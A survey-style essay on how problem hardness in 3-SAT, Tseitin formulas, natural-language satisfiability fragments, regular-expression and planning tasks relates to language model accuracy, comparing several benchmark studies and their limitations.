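NPPC's largest 3-SAT formulas are easy to solve by guessing because they have 80 variables but only 80 clauses. Guessing would almost certainly fail if they had about 340 clauses and the same number of variables. Both kinds of formula belong to the same NP-complete problem, because NP-completeness describes only a problem's worst case. Researchers can therefore vary the difficulty of 3-SAT without changing the task, and several groups have tested whether the formulas that slow down a solver also cause language models to fail.

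### Clause density and the phase transition

Adding a clause to a formula can remove solutions. Three variables have eight possible assignments of true and false. The clause "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃" fails only when x₁ is false, x₂ is true and x₃ is false, so it rules out one of the eight. There are eight different clauses that use all three variables, and each rules out a different assignment. A formula with seven of them has one solution, and a formula with all eight has none.

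In larger formulas, each clause still rules out an eighth of the assignments, but clauses often rule out the same ones. A random formula with n variables and m clauses has 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions on average. For ten variables, the average is 269 with 10 clauses, 3.3 with 43 and 0.02 with 80.

Clause density is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables. As random 3-SAT formulas get larger, the shift from solvable to unsolvable becomes abrupt. Almost every large formula has a solution when the density is below about 4.267, and almost none does when it is above. Computer scientists call this a phase transition, by analogy with water freezing.

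Solvers are slowest near the threshold. At low density, there are so many solutions that a solver soon finds one. At high density, a few choices lead to a contradiction, so the solver quickly abandons each line of search. Near the threshold, there are few solutions or none, and contradictions appear only after many choices. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) plots this easy-hard-easy pattern for MiniSat, a standard solver, on formulas with 75 variables. The number of choices MiniSat made peaked near the threshold.

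Benchmark designers have also used density to control difficulty. Srivastava and colleagues, for example, use densities from 2.5 to 4.5 as one of the difficulty settings in BeyondBench's 3-SAT task.

### Accuracy near the threshold

In *Can Large Language Models Reason?*, Hazra, Venturato and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models show the same pattern. They generated 60,000 formulas with 3 to 10 variables and densities from 1 to 11, and used about 6,000 of them. They drew the clauses at random without planting a solution, so about a third of the formulas had none. They used the MiniSat solver to identify which formulas had solutions.

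The models received the formulas either as lists of clauses written as numbers, with a minus sign for "not", or as menu puzzles in which each clause became a person's tastes. Someone who likes nachos and ratatouille but dislikes pie is satisfied if the order includes nachos, includes ratatouille or leaves out pie. In the decision version, the models had to say whether a solution existed, and in the search version, they had to give one or report that there was none.

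GPT-4 Turbo did well at low and high densities, but its accuracy on the search version fell to about 10% near the threshold. It did slightly better on the decision version. The five other models, which included GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 70B, also got worse as density rose but did not recover at high densities. Hazra and colleagues concluded that language models cannot do the true reasoning that 3-SAT requires.

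When GPT-4 Turbo only had to translate the menu puzzles into formulas for MiniSat to solve, accuracy was close to 100% at every density. The model could therefore read the puzzles, and its errors came from trying to solve them.

The extended version, *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025), tests newer models and reaches a different conclusion. The accuracy of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 again dropped to about 10% near the threshold. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, also did worse in this hard region, but it was still more accurate there than the other models were in the easy regions.

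A drop in accuracy near the threshold does not prove that a model is searching for solutions, because a model that relied on shortcuts would also do worst there. On a formula with ten variables and 10 clauses, a randomly guessed assignment works 26% of the time. With 80 clauses, fewer than 3% of formulas have a solution, so always answering "no solution" is nearly always right. With 43 clauses, near the threshold, a random guess works only 0.3% of the time and many formulas do have a solution, so both shortcuts fail.

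Hazra and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the models other than R1. They suspect, for instance, that these models associate long prompts with formulas that have no solution. They also found that these models' accuracy rose with the share of assignments that satisfied the formula, as it would for a model that guesses. R1's accuracy hardly depended on this share.

Hazra and colleagues also claim that inherent hardness, as indicated by the phase transition, explains the decline better than size or number of reasoning steps alone. Their formulas are too small to support this. A formula with ten variables has only 1,024 possible assignments, which a computer can check in a fraction of a second at any density. The threshold of 4.267 also applies only to large formulas. About 86% of random formulas with three variables and 13 clauses (a density of 4.3) have a solution. Hazra and colleagues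 define the hard region as the densities where a formula may or may not have a solution, so for formulas this small, "hard" mainly means that the answer is difficult to guess.

### How DeepSeek-R1 worked

The better evidence about R1 is its written reasoning, in which Hazra and colleagues found many of the steps a conventional solver takes. R1 picked variables that appeared often, worked out which other values followed from each choice, and returned to an earlier choice when it reached a contradiction. GPT-4o made choices in sequence and never revised an earlier one.

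R1 also made mistakes that a solver would not. It skipped clauses, or treated a variable as fixed after undoing the choice that had fixed it. Sometimes it stopped before finishing the search and answered that no solution existed. Its search was less orderly on the menu puzzles than on the lists of clauses.

Hazra and colleagues concluded that R1 "shows signs of having learned the underlying reasoning", and called this a step change. R1 shares a base model with the much weaker DeepSeek-V3, so they suggest that the improvement may come from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. They add that R1's reasoning is neither fully reliable nor complete, and that solvers handle formulas with thousands of variables.

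MiniSat gets faster again at high densities, where formulas are heavily constrained, but R1's output kept getting longer as density increased. R1 often tried several strategies before concluding that no solution existed.

Hazra and colleagues also tested two related problems that are in P: 2-SAT, which has two terms per clause, and a form of Horn-SAT in which no clause has more than one term without a "not". R1 was almost perfect on both. The other models' accuracy on 2-SAT dipped near a density of 1, where 2-SAT has its phase transition, so such dips are not limited to NP-complete problems.

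### Larger formulas and GPT-5

Zhang and colleagues repeated the density experiment with larger formulas and twelve models, including GPT-5, o1 and several versions of Claude. They used 320 formulas of 75 variables at each of five densities from 3.5 to 5.5.

Most models were right almost every time at density 3.5 and almost never at density 5 or above, so the easy-hard-easy pattern did not appear. They answered "satisfiable" to nearly everything, which is correct only at low densities. GPT-5 and o1 did much better than the rest at high densities. GPT-5 answered "satisfiable" less often as density rose, but the change was gradual and came later than the true threshold.

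The models also had to report how many choices and reversals they had made. These numbers did not peak near the threshold either, but they are weak evidence because a model can state a number without counting.

Zhang and colleagues built pairs of nearly identical formulas so that a fixed answer would not score well. They started with a formula that had no solution and made small edits, such as removing a "not" or deleting a clause, until it had one. A model gets credit for a pair only if it judges both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" scores zero, and tossing a coin for each formula scores 25% on average.

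With 25 variables, GPT-5 judged 79% of the pairs correctly, while models without extended reasoning typically scored below 20%. With 50 variables, GPT-5 scored 35%, but only about a fifth of its runs finished within the time limit. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so these results do not show where current models begin to fail.

Zhang and colleagues ran the same test on 2-SAT, and this time the results followed the complexity classes. GPT-5 still did well with 50 variables. The prompt and answer format stayed the same, so this is a closer comparison than most between a problem in P and an NP-complete one. It is not exact, because random 2-SAT formulas become unsatisfiable at about one clause per variable, so the 2-SAT formulas were probably much shorter too.

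Converting 3-SAT to another NP-complete problem changed the scores about as much as a change of class. Zhang and colleagues converted the paired 3-SAT formulas into graphs for the vertex cover problem. GPT-5's score at 25 variables fell from 79% to about 27%, although each graph had the same yes-or-no answer as its formula. The standard reduction turns a formula of this size into a graph with more than 300 nodes. This increase is modest by the standards of complexity theory, which ignores polynomial factors, but a model has to read and keep track of every node.

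### Counting a solver's conflicts

Density is only a rough guide to the difficulty of a single formula. The number of conflicts, which are contradictions that force a solver to reverse a choice, measures difficulty more directly. It can range from zero, when a chain of deductions is enough, to thousands, when the solver needs a long search.

In *ZebraLogic*, Lin, Le Bras and colleagues (2025) applied this measure to 1,000 logic puzzles with clues for working out who lives in which house, what they drink and so on. The general problem is NP-complete, and each puzzle has exactly one solution. They ran the Z3 solver on each puzzle 32 times and averaged the number of conflicts.

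Accuracy fell steeply as conflicts increased, and most models struggled with puzzles that caused more than 20. OpenAI's early reasoning model o1-preview used about 400 hidden reasoning tokens per conflict on puzzles with fewer than 20 conflicts, but its reasoning stopped growing at around 30 conflicts.

This suggests that the same puzzles are hard for solvers and models, but conflicts tend to rise with puzzle size, which has its own effect on accuracy. On the smallest puzzles, with fewer than 1,000 possible arrangements, o1 scored 97.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 84.7%. On those with at least 10 billion, they scored 42.5% and 1.0%. Larger puzzles also have more cells to fill in, all of which must be right. To isolate the effect of search, an experimenter needs instances that have about the same size and density but require very different amounts of search.

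### Two networks with nearly the same density

In *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard*, Verma (2026) built such instances from Tseitin formulas, which encode a puzzle about odd and even numbers on a network.

Suppose three roads join three towns in a triangle, and each road is either open or closed. The towns cannot all have an odd number of open roads. Each open road has two ends, so adding up the open roads at each town gives an even total, but three odd numbers add up to an odd one. The same argument works on any network in which an odd number of towns must have an odd number of open roads and the rest must have an even number.

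A Tseitin formula has one variable for each road and a few clauses for each town. In the triangle, the town between roads a and b gives the clauses "a or b" and "not a or not b". Odd and even numbers don't appear in any of the clauses. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) argues that this makes Tseitin formulas hard for language models as well as solvers, because the contradiction appears only when all the clauses are combined.

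Most modern solvers rely on a rule called resolution. From "a or b" and "not a or c", a solver can derive "b or c", because a cannot be both true and false. To prove that a formula has no solution, the solver in effect repeats this step until it reaches a contradiction. If even the shortest resolution proof is very long, the solver must run for a long time.

The length of the proof depends on the shape of the network. One of Verma's two families uses ladders, in which rungs join two parallel rows of towns. A proof can proceed along a ladder using statements about only a few roads at a time. The other family uses expanders, networks in which every large group of towns has many roads to the rest. A proof for an expander has to combine statements about many roads at once, and it takes 2ᵏ⁻¹ clauses to state that an odd number of k roads are open. Resolution proofs therefore grow polynomially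 with the size of the network for ladders and exponentially for expanders.

Expander and ladder formulas have similar numbers of clauses per variable, about 2.67 for expanders and slightly fewer for ladders, and no clause in either family has more than three terms. But at about 60 variables, Glucose, the solver that Verma used, encountered on average 51 times as many conflicts on expanders as on ladders. The expanders were also harder for five other solvers.

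The expander formulas are hard for resolution but not for every method. The argument about odd and even totals is equally short for both families, and a program that treats the clauses as parity equations can solve both in polynomial time. A language model that detected the pattern might also solve both easily.

### What the models answered

Verma gave three models the same 243 formulas and asked whether each had a solution. The set included 60 expander formulas, 60 ladder formulas, 60 satisfiable random formulas with a density of about 3, and 60 unsatisfiable random formulas with a density of about 6. The remaining three were pigeonhole formulas, which state that each of n + 1 pigeons has a hole to itself although there are only n holes. Resolution proofs for these also grow exponentially.

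| Formulas | Correct verdict | Llama 3.3 | Llama 4 | Mistral 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, density 3 | Satisfiable | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Expander | Unsatisfiable | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder | Unsatisfiable | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Random, density 6 | Unsatisfiable | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Pigeonhole (3 formulas) | Unsatisfiable | 100% | 33% | 100% |

If models struggled with the same formulas as solvers, they would do better on ladders than on expanders. Llama 3.3 did better on ladders by 20 percentage points and Mistral 3 by 17, but Llama 4 did worse by 32. These differences nearly cancel when pooled, leaving 1.7 points in favour of ladders, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.74). The individual differences for Llama 3.3 (p = 0.015) and Llama 4 (p < 0.001) are unlikely to be due to chance.

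Conflict counts did not predict accuracy on individual formulas either. Across all unsatisfiable formulas, the models were slightly more likely to be right when the solver had more conflicts. The dense random formulas were the easiest unsatisfiable ones for Glucose, but Llama 4 and Mistral 3 got almost all of them wrong.

Jiang and Cai (2026), in *Beyond Clause Count*, proposed proof length to explain why models fail on unsatisfiable formulas. They found that Tseitin families with the same number of clauses could differ substantially in difficulty. Verma also found such differences, but the order of difficulty changes from model to model, so proof length does not explain them.

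However, every expander and ladder formula in the test is unsatisfiable, so a model's accuracy on them is just how often it answered "unsatisfiable". None of the six scores is clearly better than the 50% expected from random guessing. If the models were not working out the answers, proof length could not have affected their scores. The differences in accuracy may only show which kind of formula made each model more inclined to answer "unsatisfiable".

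Requiring a model to give a solution whenever it answers "satisfiable" would help to separate guessing from solving, at least when the formula is satisfiable. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) scored both verdicts and solutions on 2-SAT. On one set of satisfiable formulas with ten clauses, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model gave the right verdict every time but a valid solution for only 1.7% of the formulas.

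The small size of the formulas is another limitation. The models received formulas with 12 to 30 variables, because larger ones would have pushed their accuracy towards zero. The 51-fold gap between expanders and ladders applies at about 60 variables. At 12 to 24 variables, expanders caused only three to four times as many conflicts as ladders, so a model could be sensitive to large differences in search and still show no clear effect here.

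The panel was also narrow, with two of its three models from the Llama family and no reasoning models. Mistral 3 gave no readable verdict on 29% of the formulas, and Verma counted these as errors. Verma excluded a fourth model, the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b, because it gave no readable verdict on 78% of the formulas. Including it would have changed the pooled difference only to 2.5 points.

### Renaming the variables

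Verma's second experiment changed how formulas looked without changing their logic. Each variable in a pigeonhole formula represents whether a certain pigeon is in a certain hole, and the variables are usually numbered in order. Verma made 15 new versions of each of five such formulas, with three to seven holes, by renumbering the variables and shuffling the clauses and the terms within them. Renumbering the variables in a resolution proof of the original gives a proof of the new version with the same number of steps.

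Llama 3.3 correctly judged all five originals unsatisfiable, but only 6.7% of the shuffled versions. Its accuracy fell by at least 86 percentage points on each formula. Llama 4 got all the originals wrong, so its accuracy could not fall, and it got 6.7% of the shuffled versions right.

The most likely explanation is that Llama 3.3 recognised a textbook example. The pigeonhole formula is famous in logic, and people usually write it the same way. To test this, Verma made satisfiable formulas that resembled pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 wrongly classified 19% of them as unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. The resemblance therefore seems to have caused some errors, but Llama 3.3 still classified most of the lookalikes correctly.

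Five original formulas and two models are too few to show how common this effect is. But a fall from 100% to 6.7% is large enough to cast doubt on any comparison between families of formulas that each look distinctive. Llama 3.3's perfect score on the three pigeonhole formulas in the main test, for example, probably reflects their familiar layout rather than any ability to prove them unsatisfiable.

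### Whether the two studies conflict

Hazra and colleagues mainly asked models to find solutions to small random formulas, while Verma asked for verdicts on formulas designed to have long or short proofs. Their results for ordinary language models are compatible. Hazra and colleagues found that these models did well only where the answer was easy to guess, and Verma found that the models' verdicts depended on how a formula looked, not on how much search it required.

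Hazra and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy near the threshold to the inherent hardness of the instances. Verma disagrees, arguing that density and hardness change together in random formulas, so one cannot tell from the drop which of them matters. Verma is right about this, and the shortcuts available at low and high densities are enough to explain the drop for ordinary models. But Verma's verdict test includes no reasoning model, so it does not contradict the claim that R1 had learned to search.

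Verma measured how many tokens one reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra, used on each kind of formula. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it typically used about 8,400 on expanders and 10,000 on ladders, although a solver's conflict counts would predict more on expanders. With twice the limit and larger formulas, it used slightly more on expanders, but the difference could have been due to chance.

The model used the most tokens on the dense random formulas. Under the lower token limit, it reached the limit on all 28 of these formulas for which it gave a verdict, and only one verdict was correct. The SAT solver Glucose typically needs about ten conflicts to show that a formula of this kind is unsatisfiable. R1's output on dense formulas is also long. A solver quickly finds contradictions in such a formula, but a model working in text has to find them in a long list of clauses and may keep looking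 for a solution that does not exist.

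## Classes beyond NP in the satisfiability of English sentences

Changing the density of 3-SAT formulas changes their difficulty but not the problem's complexity class. Two studies instead varied the class while keeping the same task, which was to decide whether a set of English sentences can all be true at once. The class depends on the grammar the sentences may use. *Can Transformers Reason in Fragments of Natural Language?* (Schlegel, Pavlov and Pratt-Hartmann, 2022) compared five grammars, and *Natural Language Satisfiability* (Madusanka, Pratt-Hartmann and Batista-Navarro, 2025) tested a similar series that extends further above NP. Pratt-Hartmann, who worked on both, had earlier helped prove which classes several of these grammars belong to.

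### Four more classes

The comparison needs classes that the benchmarks described so far do not use:

| Class | Decision problems in the class |
|---|---|
| NLOGSPACE | Those whose yes-answers a program can confirm by reading a certificate once, with memory that grows only as the logarithm of the input length |
| PSPACE | Those that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes |
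| EXPTIME | Those that a program can solve in exponential time (2 raised to a polynomial in the input length) |
| NEXPTIME | Those whose yes-answers have a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that a program can check in exponential time |

Each class in the sequence NLOGSPACE, P, NP, PSPACE, EXPTIME, NEXPTIME contains the ones before it. The last three are the exponential counterparts of the first three. *Descriptive Complexity in Lean* (2026) sets out this relationship in a library of computer-checked proofs. As with NP, the complete problems of a class are the hardest ones in it.

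### How grammar changes the class

A language fragment is a set of sentence patterns with fixed meanings. The simplest fragment here has patterns such as "Every artist is a beekeeper" and "Some carpenter is not a dentist", and any noun can have "non-" in front. Take these three sentences:

1. Every artist is a beekeeper.
2. No beekeeper is a carpenter.
3. Some artist is a carpenter.

The third sentence requires a person who is both an artist and a carpenter. The first implies that this person is a beekeeper, which the second rules out, so the set is unsatisfiable. Removing any one of the three sentences would make it satisfiable.

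"Every artist is a beekeeper" means each person is a non-artist or a beekeeper, a clause with two terms. Deciding whether a person can exist under such rules is therefore a 2-SAT problem. A solver only has to follow chains of implications, and the problem is NLOGSPACE-complete.

A relative clause adds a third term. "Every artist who is not a musician is a writer" means that each person is a non-artist, a musician or a writer. If negation can occur anywhere, such sentences can express any 3-SAT formula, so satisfiability becomes NP-complete. If the nouns and relative clauses contain no negation, satisfiability reduces to Horn-SAT, which is in P.

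Transitive verbs let sentences relate one person to another. Schlegel and colleagues give the example that if some artist hates no beekeeper, and every beekeeper hates some artist, then some artist is not a beekeeper. Otherwise the first artist would be a beekeeper and would have to hate some artist, who would also be a beekeeper, contradicting the first premise. A sentence like "Every carpenter admires some writer" can also require a new person to exist, and that person's professions may require yet another. With n nouns there are 2ⁿ combinations of professions, and a solver may have to work out which of them are possible. The problem is therefore EXPTIME-complete when the fragment has both transitive verbs and "non-", but remains NLOGSPACE-complete when the fragment has only one of them.

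Adding pronouns raises the complexity of the problem to NEXPTIME. For example, "Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him" connects the artist's feelings about a beekeeper to the beekeeper's feelings about the artist. Madusanka and colleagues prove that sentences of this kind can describe the tiling of a grid with exponentially many squares, so a short text may be true only if there are an enormous number of people.

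### The 2022 study

Schlegel and colleagues fine-tuned three language models, RoBERTa, Electra and XLNet, to classify sets of sentences as satisfiable or unsatisfiable. They trained a separate copy of each model on 60,000 random sets from each fragment and tested it on 8,000 new ones. Each set had 15 to 30 sentences, and they chose the ratio of nouns to sentences so that about half the sets were satisfiable. The automated theorem prover Vampire determined the correct label for each set.

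| Fragment | Class for which it is complete | Electra | RoBERTa | XLNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences with "non-" | NLOGSPACE | 82% | 86% | 61% | 76% |
| Verbs, no "non-" | NLOGSPACE | 96% | 95% | 89% | 93% |
| Relative clauses without "not" | P | 95% | 96% | 92% | 94% |
| Relative clauses with "not" | NP | 91% | 91% | 60% | 80% |
| Verbs and "non-" | EXPTIME | 82% | 79% | 62% | 74% |

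Accuracy did not follow the order of the classes. Electra scored 82% on both the simplest fragment and the EXPTIME-complete one. Electra and RoBERTa also did better on the NP-complete fragment than on the simplest one.

The random instances were mostly much easier than their complexity classes suggest. In the two fragments with verbs, one of which is EXPTIME-complete, an estimated 90% of the unsatisfiable sets already contained a contradiction among the sentences without verbs, so a solver for the simplest fragment would have been enough for those sets. Vampire's proofs used about as many sentences for longer sets as for shorter ones, with an average of 3.5 for sets of 15 to 30 sentences and 3.58 for sets of 30 to 45. The share of unsatisfiable sets with proofs of 12 lines or fewer ranged from 29% in the simplest fragment to 86% in the NP-complete one, which may be why two of the models did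 better on the NP-complete fragment.

Schlegel and colleagues then varied the length of the proofs. Models trained mainly on contradictions with short proofs were, on average, 25 percentage points less accurate when the proof had at least 42 lines than when it had 12 or fewer. Training on contradictions with long proofs reversed the pattern. In the P-complete fragment, these models recognised 99% of the contradictions with the longest proofs but only 33% of those with the shortest. A model that had learned a general method should be more accurate when proofs are short, so the models had probably learned to recognise the kinds of contradiction common in their training data.

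They also tested whether RoBERTa could apply what it had learned from one fragment to another:

| Trained on | Simple (NLOGSPACE) | Verbs (NLOGSPACE) | Relative clauses (P) | Relative clauses with "not" (NP) | Verbs and "non-" (EXPTIME) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 86% | 79% | 45% | 47% | 73% |
| Verbs | 61% | 95% | 48% | 50% | 63% |
| Relative clauses | 61% | 78% | 96% | 78% | 60% |
| Relative clauses with "not" | 55% | 54% | 90% | 91% | 55% |
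| Verbs and "non-" | 70% | 85% | 49% | 48% | 79% |

Always giving the more common answer would score 52% to 55%. RoBERTa trained on the NP-complete fragment did no better than this baseline on the two NLOGSPACE-complete fragments. When trained on simple sentences, it scored 73% on the EXPTIME-complete fragment, close to the 79% it scored when trained on that fragment. Shared sentence patterns explain much of this, because about 80% of the sentences in the fragments with verbs are simple. They do not explain everything, because the model trained on relative clauses scored 78% on the fragment with verbs, although the two fragments have no patterns in common.

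Schlegel and colleagues compared complexity classes before *NPHardEval* did, but they experimented on small trained classifiers and did not build a standing benchmark for models that answer prompts.

### The later study

Madusanka and colleagues paid more attention to choosing hard instances. For each fragment, they measured what share of random sets was satisfiable and used only settings where it was between 35% and 65%, by analogy with the threshold in random 3-SAT. They fine-tuned T5-large and DeBERTa-v3-large on 120,000 sets per fragment, which they labelled using the Z3 solver.

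| Sentence that the fragment adds | Class for which it is complete | T5 | DeBERTa | T5, trained on all five | T5, larger sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some non-artist is not a beekeeper | NLOGSPACE | 88.3% | 89.0% | 86.7% | 75.0% |
| Every artist who is not a musician is a writer | NP | 80.7% | 78.6% | 85.0% | 75.3% |
| Every carpenter admires some writer | EXPTIME | 79.5% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 69.0% |
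| Every carpenter who admires some writer is an electrician | EXPTIME | 75.1% | 75.2% | 83.3% | 68.9% |
| Some artist hates no beekeeper who admires him | NEXPTIME | 70.1% | 70.9% | 82.2% | 64.3% |

This time accuracy did fall as the complexity class got harder, at least for models trained on one fragment at a time. But it fell by less than 1.5 points from NP to EXPTIME, while the two EXPTIME-complete fragments differed by 4.4 points for T5 and 2.0 for DeBERTa. Madusanka and colleagues attribute the difference within EXPTIME to the second fragment's more complicated sentences.

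They also suggest that sets from the simpler fragments are easier because they are shorter. The sets average 83 words in the simplest fragment and 129 in the NP-complete one, which fits the first drop. But the three harder fragments average only 97, 110 and 123 words, so the later drops do not fit this explanation.

Training T5 on all five fragments together, with 120,000 sets from each, reduced the difference in accuracy between the simplest and hardest fragments from 18 points to 4.5. Accuracy on the NEXPTIME-complete fragment rose by 12 points. Madusanka and colleagues think that simple sentences account for much of the inference even in the complex fragments, and they question how difficult their data is. If most contradictions in the hardest fragment depend on its simpler sentences, as they did in the 2022 study, the model could improve this much without learning to handle pronouns.

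The last column shows T5's accuracy on sets with more nouns and verbs than the training sets had. Accuracy fell in every fragment, and the gap between the NLOGSPACE-complete and NP-complete fragments disappeared.

They also prompted ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without training them on the task. Only GPT-4 did clearly better than guessing, and complexity class made much less difference than it had for the fine-tuned models. The paper was under review in December 2023, so it does not cover the reasoning models released since.

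The simplest fragment is the same in both studies, and the NP-complete fragments are similar. In the 2022 study, Electra and RoBERTa did better on the NP-complete fragment than on the simplest one, while in the later study T5 and DeBERTa did worse. The complexity classes had not changed, so the reversal must come from the models, the training or the way the researchers generated the instances.

### Gains and losses above NP

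One advantage of going above NP is that P and EXPTIME provably differ, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve an EXPTIME-complete problem, even if P equals NP. The English fragments also keep the same question and answer format across classes, which NPHardEval does not.

The main disadvantage of classes beyond NP is the loss of short certificates. Nobody knows of short certificates for PSPACE-complete or EXPTIME-complete problems, and theorists have proved that NEXPTIME-complete problems have none. The standard PSPACE-complete problem, which *Cardinal Grid Slime Trail is PSPACE-Complete* (2026) uses in its proof, is to decide whether a quantified Boolean formula is true. It works like a game in which two players take turns setting the variables, one trying to make the formula true and the other false. The formula is true if the first of these players can always win. With 40 variables,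 a full winning strategy has to cover about a million sequences of moves by the opponent.

A small set of sentences may still have a small scenario that makes them all true, and a scorer could ask for that scenario and check it. But in both studies, models only had to judge whether the sentences could all be true, so a model could score about 50% by guessing.

The inputs are also so short that exponential growth in the number of combinations is hardly an obstacle. In the later study, the training sets with verbs had at most eight nouns, which allow only 256 combinations of professions. The sets without verbs had up to 16 nouns, which allow 65,536.

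Relying on a solver for answers further limits difficulty, because a benchmark can include only instances that the solver can settle. Vampire, a general-purpose prover, settled every instance in the 2022 study. Madusanka and colleagues found that Z3 took longer on sets from their chosen region than on other random sets, but they acknowledge that some were probably still trivial.

### Regular expressions

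Jin, Hahn and Han (2025), in *RegexPSPACE*, chose PSPACE-complete tasks as a more demanding test than NP-complete ones. Their tasks use regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. For example, a* stands for any number of a's, including none, and a + b stands for either a or b. So a* + aa is equivalent to a*, because both describe the same strings. One task is to decide whether two expressions are equivalent, and the other is to find the shortest equivalent of a given expression.

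Most of the models were small, and they did much worse at finding the shortest expression than at judging equivalence. Qwen2.5-14B was right on 64% of the equivalence questions but found the shortest expression 27% of the time. The best model, gpt-oss-20b at low reasoning effort, scored 85% on equivalence and 67% on finding the shortest expression. At high effort, it often repeated itself or ran out of tokens, and it found the shortest expression in 5% of cases. It gave no valid answer to 35% of the equivalence questions but was right on about 96% of the rest.

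Both tasks are PSPACE-complete, so their complexity class cannot explain the difference between them. Jin and colleagues note that deciding equivalence requires only a yes-or-no answer and that minimisation takes far more computation in practice. They also state that no labelled data existed for PSPACE or beyond, although Schlegel and colleagues had generated labelled data for EXPTIME-complete problems three years earlier.

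In *A Regex Minimization Benchmark*, Jin, Hahn and Han (2026) explain that checking an answer to a PSPACE-complete problem can require as much search as finding it. To make sure they had the shortest regular expressions, they compared each expression with all shorter ones, which limited the labelled data to four letters and a length of 15. After training on 1.1 million examples, BART, with only 139 million parameters, found the shortest expression for 86% of the test questions. On longer expressions, fewer than 0.1% of its answers were even equivalent to the original. A high score on a PSPACE-complete task can evidently come from learning the patterns of short instances.

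*Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026) uses a related scale, the Chomsky hierarchy, which ranks sets of strings by the kind of grammar needed to generate them. It reports that performance fell as the level rose. The top level includes sets for which no algorithm can decide every case, so a benchmark at that level has to use cases whose answers its designers can establish in some other way.

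### Planning

A planning problem specifies a starting state, a goal and a list of actions, each with conditions and effects. Deciding whether any sequence of actions reaches the goal is PSPACE-complete, and the shortest plan can be exponentially long, as in the Tower of Hanoi. Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, split planning into eight tasks and discussed the complexity of solving each one and of checking the answer. They did not arrange the tasks in tiers, but their results allow a comparison between easy and PSPACE-hard ones:

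| Task | Complexity | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every action that is possible now | Polynomial | 25% | 0% | 44% |
| State what an action changes | Polynomial | 78% | 79% | 89% |
| Find the first impossible step in a plan | Polynomial | 62% | 70% | 26% |
| Remove unnecessary steps from a plan | Polynomial | 54% | 5% | 46% |
| Name a fact that can never become true | PSPACE-hard | 32% | 68% | 66% |
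| Name an action that can never become possible | PSPACE-hard | 1% | 13% | 12% |
| Name a fact that every plan must make true | PSPACE-hard | 29% | 49% | 56% |
| Choose an action that brings the goal closer | PSPACE-hard | 55% | 78% | 80% |

GPT-4o averaged 55% on the polynomial tasks and 29% on the PSPACE-hard ones, as the classes would suggest. Both reasoning models did better on the PSPACE-hard tasks than on the polynomial ones. GPT-OSS-120B averaged 38.5% on the polynomial tasks and 52% on the PSPACE-hard ones, while o1-preview averaged about 51% and 54%.

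Some of the low scores on polynomial tasks come from strict marking and small slips. A list of possible actions is marked wrong if it omits an action or includes an extra one. When o1-preview failed to identify the first impossible step, it was off by one position in 86% of cases. By contrast, a model can choose a good next action without writing out the rest of the plan.

The PSPACE label applies to planning in general, where the problem can include any set of actions. Kokel and colleagues used 13 fixed domains, such as delivering packages by truck and plane, each of which is a narrower problem that may belong to a lower class. *New Complexity Results for Classical Planning Benchmarks* analyses planning competition domains individually, and most standard domains are NP-complete or easier. Kokel and colleagues also note that modern planning programs can often find collections of optimal plans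 quickly. Language models have improved at planning too. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) tested newer models on producing complete plans and accepted any valid plan, even if a shorter one existed.

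## P2NPCBench and its paired problems

GraphArena and BeyondBench use different tasks for each complexity class. *Did the Problem Actually Get Harder?* (Sayeedi, Sayeedi et al., October 2026) presents P2NPCBench, which is designed to change the class and as little else as possible by pairing twelve NP-complete problems with close relatives in P. On average, models scored 28 percentage points lower on the NP-complete problems.

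Matched pairs can help rule out other explanations for a model's scores. Zhang and colleagues had paired formulas with opposite answers to catch models that always gave the same answer. P2NPCBench pairs whole problems, which makes a difference in scores less likely to come from a change in subject matter.

A problem qualified only if it had a version in P with the same setting and one structural difference. This ruled out two problems that NPPC uses. Any simpler version of quadratic Diophantine equations is a different task. The maximum leaf spanning tree problem has a version in P, in which the graph is a tree, but a tree has only one spanning tree, so the solver would just count its leaves.

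### Forced moves and choices

Graph colouring has the simplest pair, because the two versions differ only in the number of colours. Deciding whether two colours are enough is in P, while deciding whether three are enough is NP-complete.

A graph has six vertices and the edges 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5, 1–6, 3–6 and 5–6. If each vertex must be red or blue and vertex 1 is red, its neighbours 2 and 6 must be blue, so 3 and 5 must be red and 4 must be blue. Adding an edge between 2 and 4 makes a two-colouring impossible, because they are both blue, and making vertex 1 blue instead would only turn them both red. A program can check any graph for a two-colouring this way in time proportional to the graph's size.

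With three colours, the same graph allows choices. Suppose vertex 1 is red and vertex 2 is blue. Vertex 3 can be red or green. If it is green, vertex 4 must be red, and vertex 5 can be blue or green. If vertex 5 is blue, vertex 6 has a red, a green and a blue neighbour, so no colour is left for it. One of the earlier choices may have been wrong, so this dead end does not prove that the graph has no three-colouring. Changing vertex 5 to green lets vertex 6 be blue. In a large graph there may be hundreds of such choices, and each one can double the number of cases.

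The pair for satisfiability works the same way. If a is false in the clause "a or b", then b must be true. If a is false in "a or b or c", either of the others could make the clause true.

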